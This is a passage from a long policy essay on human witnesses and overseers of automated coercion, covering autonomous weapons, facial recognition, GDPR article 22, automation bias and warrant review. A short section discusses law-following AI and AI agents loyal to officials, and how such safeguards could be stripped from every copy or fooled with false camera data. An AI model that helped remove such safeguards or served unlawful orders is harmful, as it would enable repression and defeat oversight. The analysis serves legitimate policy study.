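More witnesses would stop more unlawful operations, but also more that are lawful. If ten witnesses could each stop an operation, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of stopping an unlawful one, together they would stop it about 65 per cent of the time. If each also independently halted 2 per cent of lawful operations by mistake, the ten together would halt about 18 per cent of them.

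These figures assume that witnesses are chosen at random. But an agency can easily keep using the same few cooperative people, as police in India have shown, and armed forces select for obedience more openly. In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. A government that picked its own witnesses would probably avoid people who asked such questions.

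People who only stand by may also be especially likely to go along. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes experiments in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 went on to the highest voltage. When the volunteer had a minor task and someone else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. When two people working for Milgram, posing as volunteers, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage.

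Some volunteers may have doubted that the shocks were real, so the exact figures do not apply to a battlefield. Still, the volunteers with the minor task were in much the same position as witnesses, and almost all of them let the shocks continue. The effect of the two refusers suggests witnesses should work in pairs or small groups and be able to talk to one another. It also means their decisions would not be independent, so a group would refuse together or give in together more often than the calculation for ten witnesses implies.

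The number of chances for refusal also depends on how a government distributes its witnesses. If one person watches 1,000 machines on a screen, there is one chance of refusal where there might have been 1,000. Placing a person beside each machine would restore many of those chances, but it would also bring back the staffing costs that automation was supposed to save.

A statute requiring a human witness will not stop a group that is willing to overthrow a constitution. To restrain such a group, the machines would have to be built so that they cannot act without the witness's consent. American nuclear missile crews work on a similar principle, because one officer cannot launch alone. But engineers who control the software may be able to remove this safeguard, and a coup's leaders could threaten the witness's family to get that consent.

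A witness can do even less about the slower process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a state gradually stops listening to people it no longer needs, every step may be lawful, and there may never be a moment when refusing would make sense.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Developers could make the machine itself refuse instead of putting a person beside it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users order them not to. They are particularly worried about governments using "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to an official and willing to break the law. They argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving the agents rights. Davidson and colleagues similarly want AI developers and governments to set rules against helping with coups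 and to test systems for secret loyalties.

Refusal by the machine itself has advantages over a human witness. It would work in every machine at once, and a machine has no pension or family that someone could threaten. It would also be fast enough to stop a step that a person could not interrupt in time.

All copies of the system would share the same training and so the same mistakes, and someone who removes the safeguard from one copy can remove it from all. A commander could also deceive the system by telling it that unarmed protesters are an armed mob, or by supplying false camera images. A government that controls the legislature can make repression lawful before ordering it, although O'Keefe and colleagues could answer that constitutions and international law would still apply in many cases.

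A person and a law-following machine could compensate for some of each other's faults. The witness can see that the crowd is unarmed when the data wrongly indicate that it is armed. Outside inspectors could check that the machine is running the approved software and refuse to let it leave the depot if it is not. Inspection is a better use of people than hoping that a witness will react quickly in the street, because inspectors have time and no crowd to contend with.

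### Rules for people near autonomous weapons

The main US policy on these weapons has been Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

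A commander may meet the requirement for human judgement beforehand, by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against which kinds of target. The rule does not require anyone to be beside the weapon, watch it or approve each shot. If the weapon cannot finish within the limits the commander intended, it must end the engagement or seek further input from the operator. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

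The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most new systems before development and again before use. It exempts some, such as weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive relies mainly on officials who decide before a battle and operators who can intervene during it, and it does not provide for an independent witness.

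A human witness to an automated attack would often have trouble doing anything useful. A ship has only 25 seconds to respond to a missile that comes into view 25 kilometres away and travels at one kilometre a second. Armies also give drones more autonomy so that they can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot. When that link fails, a remote witness can neither see the attack nor stop it. A witness close enough to see the target in person would be in danger and could be on only one of many battlefields.

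A witness can do more in slower operations. Someone could watch a commander choose the area, duration and target types for an autonomous patrol, object if the area includes a hospital, and report to a military prosecutor outside the commander's unit. This witness would not need to keep up with the weapon because they would be watching the human decision.

International rules are further off. On 21 November 2026, a UN-backed conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules that could limit killing by machines without human control. The conference is part of a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. It decides by consensus, so any one of those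 countries can block an agreement.

The draft agreement became weaker during the final night of talks. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) says that at about two in the morning the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but ABC News also describes the result as a softened agreement with no commitment to binding rules.

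The decision does not yet require any person to be near an autonomous weapon or to control one. States must still follow the existing laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians whether a person or a machine carries them out. If the negotiators write a rule about people, they will have to choose whether a person must approve each attack, be able to call it off, or only be told about it.

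## Public acceptance, legal status and blame

A witness who prevents nothing can still be useful to the agency that sent them. The public may accept the coercive step more readily when a person is present, and the agency may avoid a law that covers only fully automated decisions. The agency also has someone at the scene to blame if something goes wrong.

### How much a human adds to acceptance

Nobody seems to have tested how people react to a human who only watches an automated system. The nearest experiment, *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), showed 294 Americans short descriptions of a computer program making government decisions, such as which prisoners to release early or which neighbourhoods the police should patrol. Each description gave the share of decisions that had turned out wrong, from 10 to 50 per cent. The organisation had either told citizens about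 the program, hired a professional to oversee the decision, or done neither. Participants rated how legitimate the decision was on a scale from −100 to +100.

The average rating was −26 with neither notice nor oversight, −4 with notice and +9 with an overseer. A separate group of 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans alone at −9 on average, lower than the rating for a program with an overseer.

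The descriptions did not say what the overseer did or whether the overseer could change anything. Participants may have assumed that the overseer would correct mistakes, but the researchers varied the error rate independently, so decisions with an overseer were wrong just as often. In their statistical model, having an overseer raised perceived legitimacy by about 34 points compared with having neither notice nor oversight, while every extra ten percentage points of error lowered it by about 11. A supervised program that was wrong 40 per cent of the time would therefore seem about as legitimate as a secret, unsupervised one that was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

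Having an overseer also helped most where mistakes do the most harm. Compared with notice alone, it added 19 points for parole and 17 for police patrols, but only 2 for repairing potholes, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Whether people notice that a review is nominal

Later experiments define the human's role more precisely. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of three kinds of government decision. One was whether the police would search everyone in a small part of a city for weapons. Each participant read about one of four procedures, and the table gives each procedure's average rating across all three decisions.

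| Procedure | Fairness, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| The official always does their own analysis as well as using the computer's | 5.20 |
| The official decides without a computer | 4.89 |
| The official usually relies on the computer and sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 |
| The computer decides and the official cannot override it | 4.64 |

Thorough review scored 0.56 points higher than the computer alone, while occasional review scored only 0.20 higher. But occasional review still scored about the same as an official working unaided, even though participants had read a frank description of how little the reviewing official did, which a police force would have no reason to publish.

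Job applicants distinguished less between forms of human involvement. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose eight times between two hiring systems. People were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human decided after seeing the AI's suggestions than if the AI decided alone. They were 25.7 points more likely to choose it if the AI screened applicants first and a human chose among those who passed.

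In the second system, no human sees the applications that the AI rejects, so nobody can reinstate an applicant it wrongly excludes. Applicants still gave it about 90 per cent as much credit as the first. Their slight preference for the first system did not grow when the stated error rate rose. It should have grown if they were thinking about who could correct the errors. The second system deserves some of the credit, because a human makes the final choice among the remaining applicants. Hiring is also not coercive, and people may be more suspicious of a system that can fine or arrest them.

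Criminal cases are closer to coercion. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. They thought an algorithm's decisions were less fair than a human's, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the review was minimal. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 264 people also rated a judge working with AI much like a human judge.

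Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm acceptable. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same term to talk of a "human in the loop" that mainly serves to make a system look good, as greenwashing does for polluters.

### When a human adds nothing, or makes things worse

A person who only supervises may add less than these results imply. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies that compared fully automated decisions with decisions under human supervision. In one, a person supervised every decision, and in the other, only the algorithm's low-confidence decisions. Neither study found a significant difference in perceived fairness.

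Yurrita and colleagues then gave the human a larger role. Their 223 participants read about a city that used software to find illegal holiday lets. In one version the software's finding led directly to a warning letter, and in the other a civil servant assessed the finding and decided whether to send the letter. Participants rated the decision-maker as much more able when the civil servant was involved, and this involvement explained about 32 per cent of the variation in their ratings. They also rated it as more well-meaning. That effect was smaller but still clear, although the average rating was slightly below neutral even with the civil servant.

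Waldman and Martin's participants gave an overseer a lot of credit, perhaps because each rated 30 descriptions and could easily see which ones included an overseer. Yurrita and colleagues mention another study in which, for complex tasks, people preferred a human working with an algorithm only if they saw the alternatives side by side. A driver who gets a fine in the post sees just one procedure, so an overseer may increase acceptance less in practice than the experiments suggest.

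Acceptance also depends on whom people expect the human to be. *Power in the Loop* examines China's Health Code, which sorted people by their risk of having COVID-19. When respondents considered a quarantine decision they were confident was mistaken, they were less likely to call it reasonable if officials had taken part than if the system had decided alone. Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration were especially likely to favour automated decisions, probably because they expected officials to treat them worse. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that human review closed the fairness gap completely for white and conservative Americans but only partly for Black liberals.

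Outside an experiment, people may not notice the witness. In a court-ordered trial, New York police gave body cameras to officers in 20 precincts and compared those precincts with 20 others. Telephone surveys before and after found no significant difference in what residents thought of the police, even among people who had recently dealt with an officer.

Braga, MacDonald and McCabe (2022), in *Body-worn Cameras, Lawful Police Stops, and NYPD Officer Compliance*, found 21 per cent fewer complaints against officers who wore cameras. These officers also reported nearly 39 per cent more stops, and more of the reported stops lacked a constitutional justification, probably because officers had previously left such stops unrecorded. Cameras therefore helped to reveal unlawful stops, but they did not improve the public's opinion of the police. According to Justice Roundtable's *How Body Cameras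 Affect Community Members’ Perceptions of Police* (2017), people often cannot correctly remember whether the officer they met was wearing a camera.

### Acceptance that a witness might earn

People who accept a decision more readily because a human was there may have good reason to. Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, finds that people care about how an authority treats them as well as about the result. They want to have their say, understand the reasons and be treated with respect. In a 1990 experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, people thought a procedure was fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to change the decision.

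Wang and colleagues' own results fit this idea. Applicants were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a human could reconsider a rejection. This effect barely changed whether the AI wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified people. If applicants valued reconsideration only as a way of correcting mistakes, it should have mattered more at the higher error rate. They may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many mistakes, but they may also have valued the right to be heard for its own sake.

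On this view, a visitor who explains why the power is about to go off and listens to the household gives it something of value, even if the disconnection goes ahead. Studies of real encounters offer some support for this. In a randomised trial in New Haven, Connecticut, police officers made short, friendly, non-enforcement visits to residents, whose attitudes to the police improved substantially. Justice Roundtable reports that satisfaction was higher with fair treatment by an officer than with a camera alone, and highest with both.

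But these benefits come from what the person does. An Ohio officer parked beside a traffic camera did not explain anything to the drivers it photographed, and a monitor who sits silently through a deportation offers the deportee little comfort.

Some of the benefit can also be achieved without a human. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested 4,250 participants in three kinds of public decision and found that giving people sufficiently individual reasons made automated decisions seem fairer and largely closed the gap with human ones. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found that a hearing before an AI judge also narrowed the gap, as did making the AI's decisions easier to interpret. A fine with a clear explanation and a prompt hearing might therefore seem fairer than one with a silent human witness.

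An apology is harder to automate, but a witness is not well placed to give one either. They can say they are sorry about what is happening, but if they did not cause it and cannot fix it, that may be little help to someone who has lost their electricity.

People trust AI more when a human is involved, and In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* suggests this may be because they think the human can correct mistakes, explain the result, change their mind or take responsibility. If a witness can do none of these things, acceptance based on that belief is unwarranted.

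An agency could guard against this by having witnesses say at the start what they can and cannot do. For example, a visitor might say, "I can't stop the disconnection, but I will write down what you tell me, and the company has to reply within five days." If people still think the procedure is fairer than one without a visitor, the visitor has earned their acceptance. No one seems to have tested this in an experiment.

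### The rule on solely automated decisions

A human's involvement can change which law applies. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a company that relies on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

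The word "solely" in article 22 gives companies a reason to involve an employee. If the employee has a real part in the decision, the article no longer applies and the person affected loses the rights it grants. A household could therefore have stronger rights when software cuts off its power without human involvement than when a clerk approves the software's list.

European data protection authorities warn in their guidance on article 22 that a company cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. To count, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A witness who decides nothing would fail this test, so sending one should not change the household's rights.

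The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal because its systems indicated fraud. It said that a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts, and had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. The court concluded that human involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain to the drivers how it had reached its decisions.

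In a related case on the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's software assigned drivers fraud scores and earnings profiles and used these when allocating rides. The court held that this too was automated decision-making under article 22.

The Uber ruling helps people facing a sham review because the court expected the company to produce evidence of a real one. A driver cannot know how long someone in another country spent on their file. But the drivers needed several years of litigation to get an explanation, and most people who receive a small fine will not go to court over it. Companies can also respond by improving their records without improving the reviews. American mortgage companies, for example, had signed and notarised records of checks that hardly took place.

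Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which one organisation ran the automated system and another employed the human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for how likely people were to repay a loan, and a bank used a woman's score when it refused her credit. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The same reasoning could apply to a police force that buys a list of suspects from a software company and nearly always acts on it. The list could still count as an automated decision even if an officer signed each arrest form, although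 police work mostly comes under separate data protection rules rather than article 22.

### Laws that ask for meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so sham involvement does not count. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. When a significant decision lacks meaningful involvement, the organisation must tell the person affected about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

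The British test requires more than a human taking part, and a witness with no say would clearly fail it. But the act does not set out how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs. It also lets ministers decide by regulation what counts as meaningful, and a government under pressure to automate could use this power to accept cursory checks. The act has also relaxed the restrictions on most solely automated decisions, so much more now depends on the safeguards that apply after a decision is made.

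Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. Developers must design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them safely. A witness who could not stop the system would not satisfy these rules. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) explains that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

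For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, article 14 also bars the user from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate, and these are the users most likely to arrest someone because of a false match.

The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, such as policing and recruitment. For AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

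A legal duty to oversee a system does not ensure that people oversee it well. The AI Act requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether this duty is enough, because the bias also depends on how the system is designed and where people use it. According to In-Mind, oversight under the act is meant to build trust as well as reduce risk, but the evidence that it builds trust is much stronger. A company could therefore formally comply and gain its customers' confidence without making its system any safer.

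### Taking the blame

When an automated system does harm, people often blame the nearest human. The anthropologist M.C. Elish, who helped coin the term "liability sponge", calls someone who takes the blame despite having little control a "moral crumple zone". This person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

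In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the researcher Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for an essentially automatic process in which a human serves only as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is the use of airline booking data to select travellers for police searches. EU law requires a person to review each automated match, but a reviewer who has only a few seconds and little information may have no real basis for rejecting it. Wagner would judge the human's role by factors such as their time, qualifications, access to information and authority to change the outcome.

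The best-known criminal case about such a job began on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, which made her an operator. She was looking down until about a second before the crash. Prosecutors said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone.

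Federal investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and was not designed to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, to stop the two systems interfering with each other. Some months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The investigators gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers.

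In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had a brake pedal and would have had time to use it if she had been watching. It was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But she did not design the software, disable the emergency brakes or decide that one person was enough to monitor the car, and she was the only person criminally charged.

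A witness with no way to stop the system would deserve much less blame, but might still get some. The law could protect witnesses by matching their liability to their powers. A witness should be liable for signing a false statement, or for ignoring an obvious danger when they had a working stop button. A witness who could only watch should not be liable for failing to prevent the harm.

Holding the company liable instead of the witness would also be better for the people whom the system might harm. Suppose an electricity company could spend $60,000 to repair a fault and prevent a wrongful disconnection that would lead to $100,000 in damages. The repair is worth paying for. But if a court would make the witness responsible for half the damages, the repair would save the company only $50,000, and leaving the fault would be cheaper. Many countries limit this problem by making employers pay for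 harm that their employees negligently cause at work. A company might avoid that by hiring its witnesses as independent contractors, so the law should make it liable for the system's mistakes regardless of who employs the witness.

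## Whether the witness notices errors, and how to test it

A witness can object, press a stop button or give useful testimony only after noticing that something is wrong. If an automated system cuts off a household's power by mistake and the witness at the door does not notice, fair rules about blame do not help that household.

### What the witness needs to see

Someone who watches a machine act usually sees only the action. When a company remotely cuts off a home's electricity, a visitor outside sees the hall light go out, whether the household owes a year's bills or paid yesterday. The visitor needs four more pieces of information to tell whether the cutoff is an error.

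| Information | Example | What the witness can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The target | The name, address and meter number | Notice that the order is for the flat next door |
| The reason | A payment of $412, due on 3 March, did not arrive | Notice that the law does not allow disconnection for this kind of debt |
| The evidence | The payment records and any medical certificate | Compare them with what the household says and shows |
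| The time left | Ten minutes until the switch opens | Decide whether to check further or object at once |

Some of the evidence, such as a customer's bank receipt, has to come from outside the system, because if the company's computer has lost a payment, its own records will still show the debt.

The witness also has to know what a lawful case looks like. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper on oversight while a system is running, notes that the overseers are usually subject experts or people trained to detect AI failures. A neighbour can tell that the visitor has come to the wrong flat, but may not know that a doctor's certificate blocks the disconnection. A one-page list of the permitted grounds would supply much of this knowledge.

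Longer explanations are not necessarily better. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more even when it was wrong, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at detecting its errors. Spatola cites a Stanford University analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when using them is easier than doing the whole task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. "No payment since 3 March" meets the first condition because a receipt can disprove it in seconds, whereas nobody at a doorstep can check "Non-payment risk 0.87".

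### Automation bias

A witness with all the right information may still not use it. Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, the person follows the machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some participants a computer aid that was usually right and others only the instruments. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when the instruments contradicted it. They did worse on the monitoring task than the people without the aid.

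Later research has found similar effects with AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

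The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own field. Much of the bias in experiments may therefore occur because participants have no good reason to check the system's output.

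That is not very reassuring about witnesses. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient and face a lawsuit. A witness who decides nothing, knows little about electricity bills and gets the same pay whether or not they notice an error is more like the online worker.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A witness who can let a disconnection proceed by doing nothing, but must fill in a three-page form to object, will probably object too rarely. Witnesses should be able to object by pressing one button or making one phone call, and fill in the form afterwards.

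According to Green, training reduces some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the machine's output. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI that was usually but not always right, found that giving them useful help was difficult. A more promising method is to have people form a view before they see the machine's. A visitor could write down who lives in the home and what they say about the debt before opening the company's file.

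### Attention over a long shift

People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Mackworth was studying the problem for the air force, whose radar operators had to watch for faint signals on long patrols.

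People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even without fatigue. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

A witness to a fairly accurate system is in the second situation. At 90 seconds a case, the witness sees 20 cases in half an hour. If 2 per cent of cases are wrong, about two-thirds of those half-hours will contain no wrong cases. An agency can rotate its witnesses every half hour to limit fatigue, but that does not make errors more common. The problem is probably smaller for someone who visits six homes a day, because each visit is a new event with a different person.

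### Forty-one policies that rely on human oversight

Green collected 41 laws, bills and official documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them into three approaches. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of the three.

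Restricting solely automated decisions invites rubber-stamping. Discretion requires more of officials, but they often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and detained them instead. Judges also often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" involvement, but they suggest that the person should be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that people can do these things well enough to improve the result.

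Green expects this problem to last, since agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

This argument is strong for predictions but weaker for plain facts. A visitor cannot predict who will pay next month better than a computer can, but can easily see that a house is empty or that a baby lives there. Green also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that scores reports of child neglect. The human reviewers of Michigan's fraud accusations also seem to have done some good. Many of the experiments behind the pessimistic view used people who had little reason to try.

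The evidence therefore shows that human oversight is unreliable, but not that it is useless. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they use the algorithm. This requirement is sensible even if he is too pessimistic about people, because a legislature cannot tell from a rule's wording whether witnesses will notice errors.

### Face-recognition officers in London

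The London police's use of live facial recognition offers an unusual chance to estimate how many of a machine's errors people catch in the street. The system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Because the officers decide whether to stop the person, they are reviewers rather than witnesses and have more reason to look closely.

Fussey and Murray observed six trials, beginning in June 2018, for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). They could analyse 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and found the other 26 credible enough to act on. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22, and 14 of them were the wrong person.

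The officers did improve on the machine. If all the matches they rejected were wrong, stopping everyone the system matched would have found the right person about a fifth to a quarter of the time, while the officers' stops did so 36 per cent of the time. But they still acted on many bad matches, and Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". A one-in-three chance of finding someone wanted for a serious crime may justify a brief identity check, but the check then catches the mistake only after the wrong person has been stopped in the street.

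The technology has improved since then, and according to SW Londoner the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that in the year to September 2025 the force scanned more than three million faces, made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

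| | Six trials from June 2018 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts with a known outcome | 30, if every rejected match was wrong | 10 |
| Officers did not stop the person | 16 (53%) | 4 (40%) |
| Officers stopped the person | 14 (47%) | 6 (60%) |

False alerts are now rare, but there is no sign that officers have become better at rejecting them. With only ten cases, the true share they reject could be anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent, so they may have got better or worse. Officers may also have lost sight of some of the four people they did not stop, rather than rejecting the alerts. The improvement for Londoners seems to come almost entirely from the software and how the force sets it up.

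The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for "last year", none of which led to an arrest, and stresses that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. All of this could be true even if the officers fail to recognise most false alerts. The force also quotes a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent of all faces scanned. An officer looking at an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false, which can be high even when the rate per face is tiny. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That error rate per face is at least as low as the Metropolitan Police's.

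A wrong match can also harm someone who is not arrested. In February 2024 the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. This looks like a commission error, because the officers kept believing the machine despite good evidence against the match.

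In newer deployments, the force fixes cameras to lampposts and monitors them remotely, with officers nearby to stop people. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, which led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The remote operator can take time to compare the photographs, while the officer in the street can see the person and read their documents. Either could catch a mistake that the other missed, if the officer does not treat the operator's message as proof.

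### What a 98 per cent approval rate can mean

American police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home. The judge reads the officer's sworn statement and decides whether there is probable cause, a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), the largest study of this review process, analysed 33,465 warrant applications that officers submitted electronically in Utah between March 2017 and January 2020.

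Judges approved 93 per cent of applications at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

The high approval rate is consistent with both careful and careless review. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applications lack probable cause. A judge who reads them all and rejects exactly those 20 approves 98 per cent. So does a judge who reads none and rejects 20 at random, but that judge lets through nearly all of the bad ones. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the applications' quality, so they could not say how many the judges should have rejected.

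A high approval rate could mean that the rule works. An officer who has to write down the grounds for a search and swear to them may drop a weak case before a judge sees it, and the data don't include searches that officers never requested.

The review times are better evidence of poor scrutiny. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time search without knocking, though the application contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Reading them at an ordinary 240 words a minute would take 11 minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. But speed is also an imperfect guide. Judges who had been criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than others after allowing for other differences, perhaps because they knew where to look for faults.

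Some judges approved almost every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 per cent. If they received similar cases, they must have applied different standards or paid different amounts of attention. But their cases may have differed, because officers said in interviews that they sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. Officers could also revise and resubmit an application after a refusal, and they submitted one 17 times.

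To better assess the quality of the decisions, the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved applications. They found several with very thin grounds, though most of the faults they noticed were less serious. They also read 40 applications that judges had approved within a minute. In one, the judge took 39 seconds to authorise the seizure of a rose gold iPhone without specifying whose it was. Reading the cases was slow, but it revealed faults that approval rates and review times could not. The researchers could not see the applications that judges had refused, so they could not tell whether those refusals were right.

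### An illustrative audit

An auditor can estimate what a witness requirement achieves by multiplying four numbers:

wrongs prevented = cases × share that are wrong × chance that the witness notices × chance that an objection succeeds

As a hypothetical example, suppose an automated system takes 10,000 coercive steps a month and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are wrong. Witnesses notice and object to 30 per cent of the wrong steps, and half of their objections succeed. The witnesses then prevent 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 wrong steps a month, and the other 170 go ahead.

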